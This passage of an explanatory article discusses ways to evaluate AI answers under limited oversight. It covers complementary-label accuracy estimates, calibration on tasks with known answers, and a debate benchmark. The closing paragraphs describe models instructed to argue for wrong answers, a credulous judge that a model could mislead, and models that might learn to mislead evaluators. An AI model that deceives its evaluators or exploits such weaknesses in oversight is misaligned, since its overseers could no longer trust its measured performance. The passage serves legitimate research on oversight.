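If the AI's answer is right, it never matches a ruled-out option. If it is wrong, it matches with probability $1/(K-1)$, because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the $K-1$ wrong ones. Each match therefore stands for $K-1$ errors on average. If $\hat q$ is the share of complementary labels that the AI's answers avoid, the estimated accuracy is

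$$\hat A = 1-(K-1)(1-\hat q) = (K-1)\,\hat q-(K-2).$$

Suppose there are four options and 300 complementary labels, and the AI chose the ruled-out option 24 times. Then $\hat q$ is 92% and the estimated accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.08 = 76%. This is a form of importance sampling in which the overseer detects each error with a known probability of 1/3, so each detected error gets a weight of 3.

The price is higher variance. To match the precision of $n$ full answers, the overseer needs

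$$n\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)$$

complementary labels, where $A$ is the true accuracy. In the example, this is about 3.6 times as many. With 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many. Yin and colleagues therefore combine the estimate with one from the available full answers, giving more weight to the estimate with the lower variance.

They tested the method with small OpenAI models on standard benchmarks. The table gives accuracy estimates averaged over three runs. The estimates in the complementary-only column use enough labels to match the variance of the full-answer sample.

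| Benchmark | All full answers | Sample of full answers | Complementary labels only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 78.0% | 78.3% | 75.7% | 78.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 92.7% | 92.9% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
| GPQA (science) | 59.5% | 64.2% | 63.7% | 65.1% |
| MATH, with written reasoning | 83.9% | 84.9% | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The combined estimates varied less than those from full answers alone. On MedQA, the standard deviation within a run fell from 1.5 to 1.1 points. On a set of Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, the standard deviation was 16.5 points with complementary labels alone, 7.1 with full answers alone, and 6.5 with both.

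Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide two programs that automatically design AI agents. The resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks. For each program, they tried both $\hat q$ and $\hat A$ as the score and reported the better result, which may overstate the gains somewhat.

The researchers generated the complementary labels in these experiments from known answers, without human experts, so every rejection was correct. If 2% of rejections wrongly ruled out the right answer, independently of the AI's mistakes, the estimate in the example would be about 4 points too low. An AI that made the same mistake as the expert would avoid the right answer and receive credit for doing so.

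The random choice of option is also essential. Suppose the experts instead rule out an obviously wrong option, and the AI picks it in only one in ten of its errors. Matches then fall from 8% to 2.4%, and the estimated accuracy rises from 76% to 93%.

The method avoids the shared-error problem by assuming that the labels are true but incomplete. This suits questions where several people each know part of the answer. If each expert can reliably judge one option, asking all of them would reveal the right answer, so the method saves effort on questions that people could answer together. It cannot score an answer that all the experts would misjudge. Yin and colleagues also acknowledge that open-ended problems may not divide into options.

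### Calibrating on tasks with known answers

An overseer can measure the shared error on tasks with known answers, such as programs with unit tests, and subtract it elsewhere. If evaluators approve 82% of answers to such tasks and the true rate is 75%, the correction is −7 points. This works if the error is the same on tasks without known answers. If evaluators wrongly approve 20% of all answers to those tasks and wrongly reject none, the corrected estimate is still 13 points too high.

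The transport test that Landesberg and Narayan recommend needs trusted labels from the target, which do not exist here. The overseer can run a weaker test by calibrating on some checkable subjects and predicting the evaluators' error on another. Success across many subjects would be encouraging, as it would be with the library of surrogate indices that Athey and colleagues propose. But every subject in the test has known answers, so the test has no overlap with subjects whose answers are unknown. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, warn that oversight methods that do well in experiments may work only in areas where the truth is available.

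They also show why high accuracy on checkable tasks can be misleading. In their trial on school mathematics, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge that believed whatever the model told it would have scored above 90% without providing any oversight. The same judge would also believe a later model that argued for wrong answers.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure how much better a model does by arguing for the truth. Let $p_{\rm true}$ be the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the model argues for it, and $p_{\rm false}$ the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the model argues for that one. Their measure is $\log p_{\rm true}-\log p_{\rm false}$, which is about 0.29 when $p_{\rm true}=0.8$ and $p_{\rm false}=0.6$. For the judge that believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and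 the measure is zero.

In their small experiment, with 100 questions and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate gave truthful models a larger advantage than any other method tested. The researchers had to instruct the models to defend wrong answers, and those arguments may be easier to see through than the ones a model would learn if training rewarded it for misleading evaluators.
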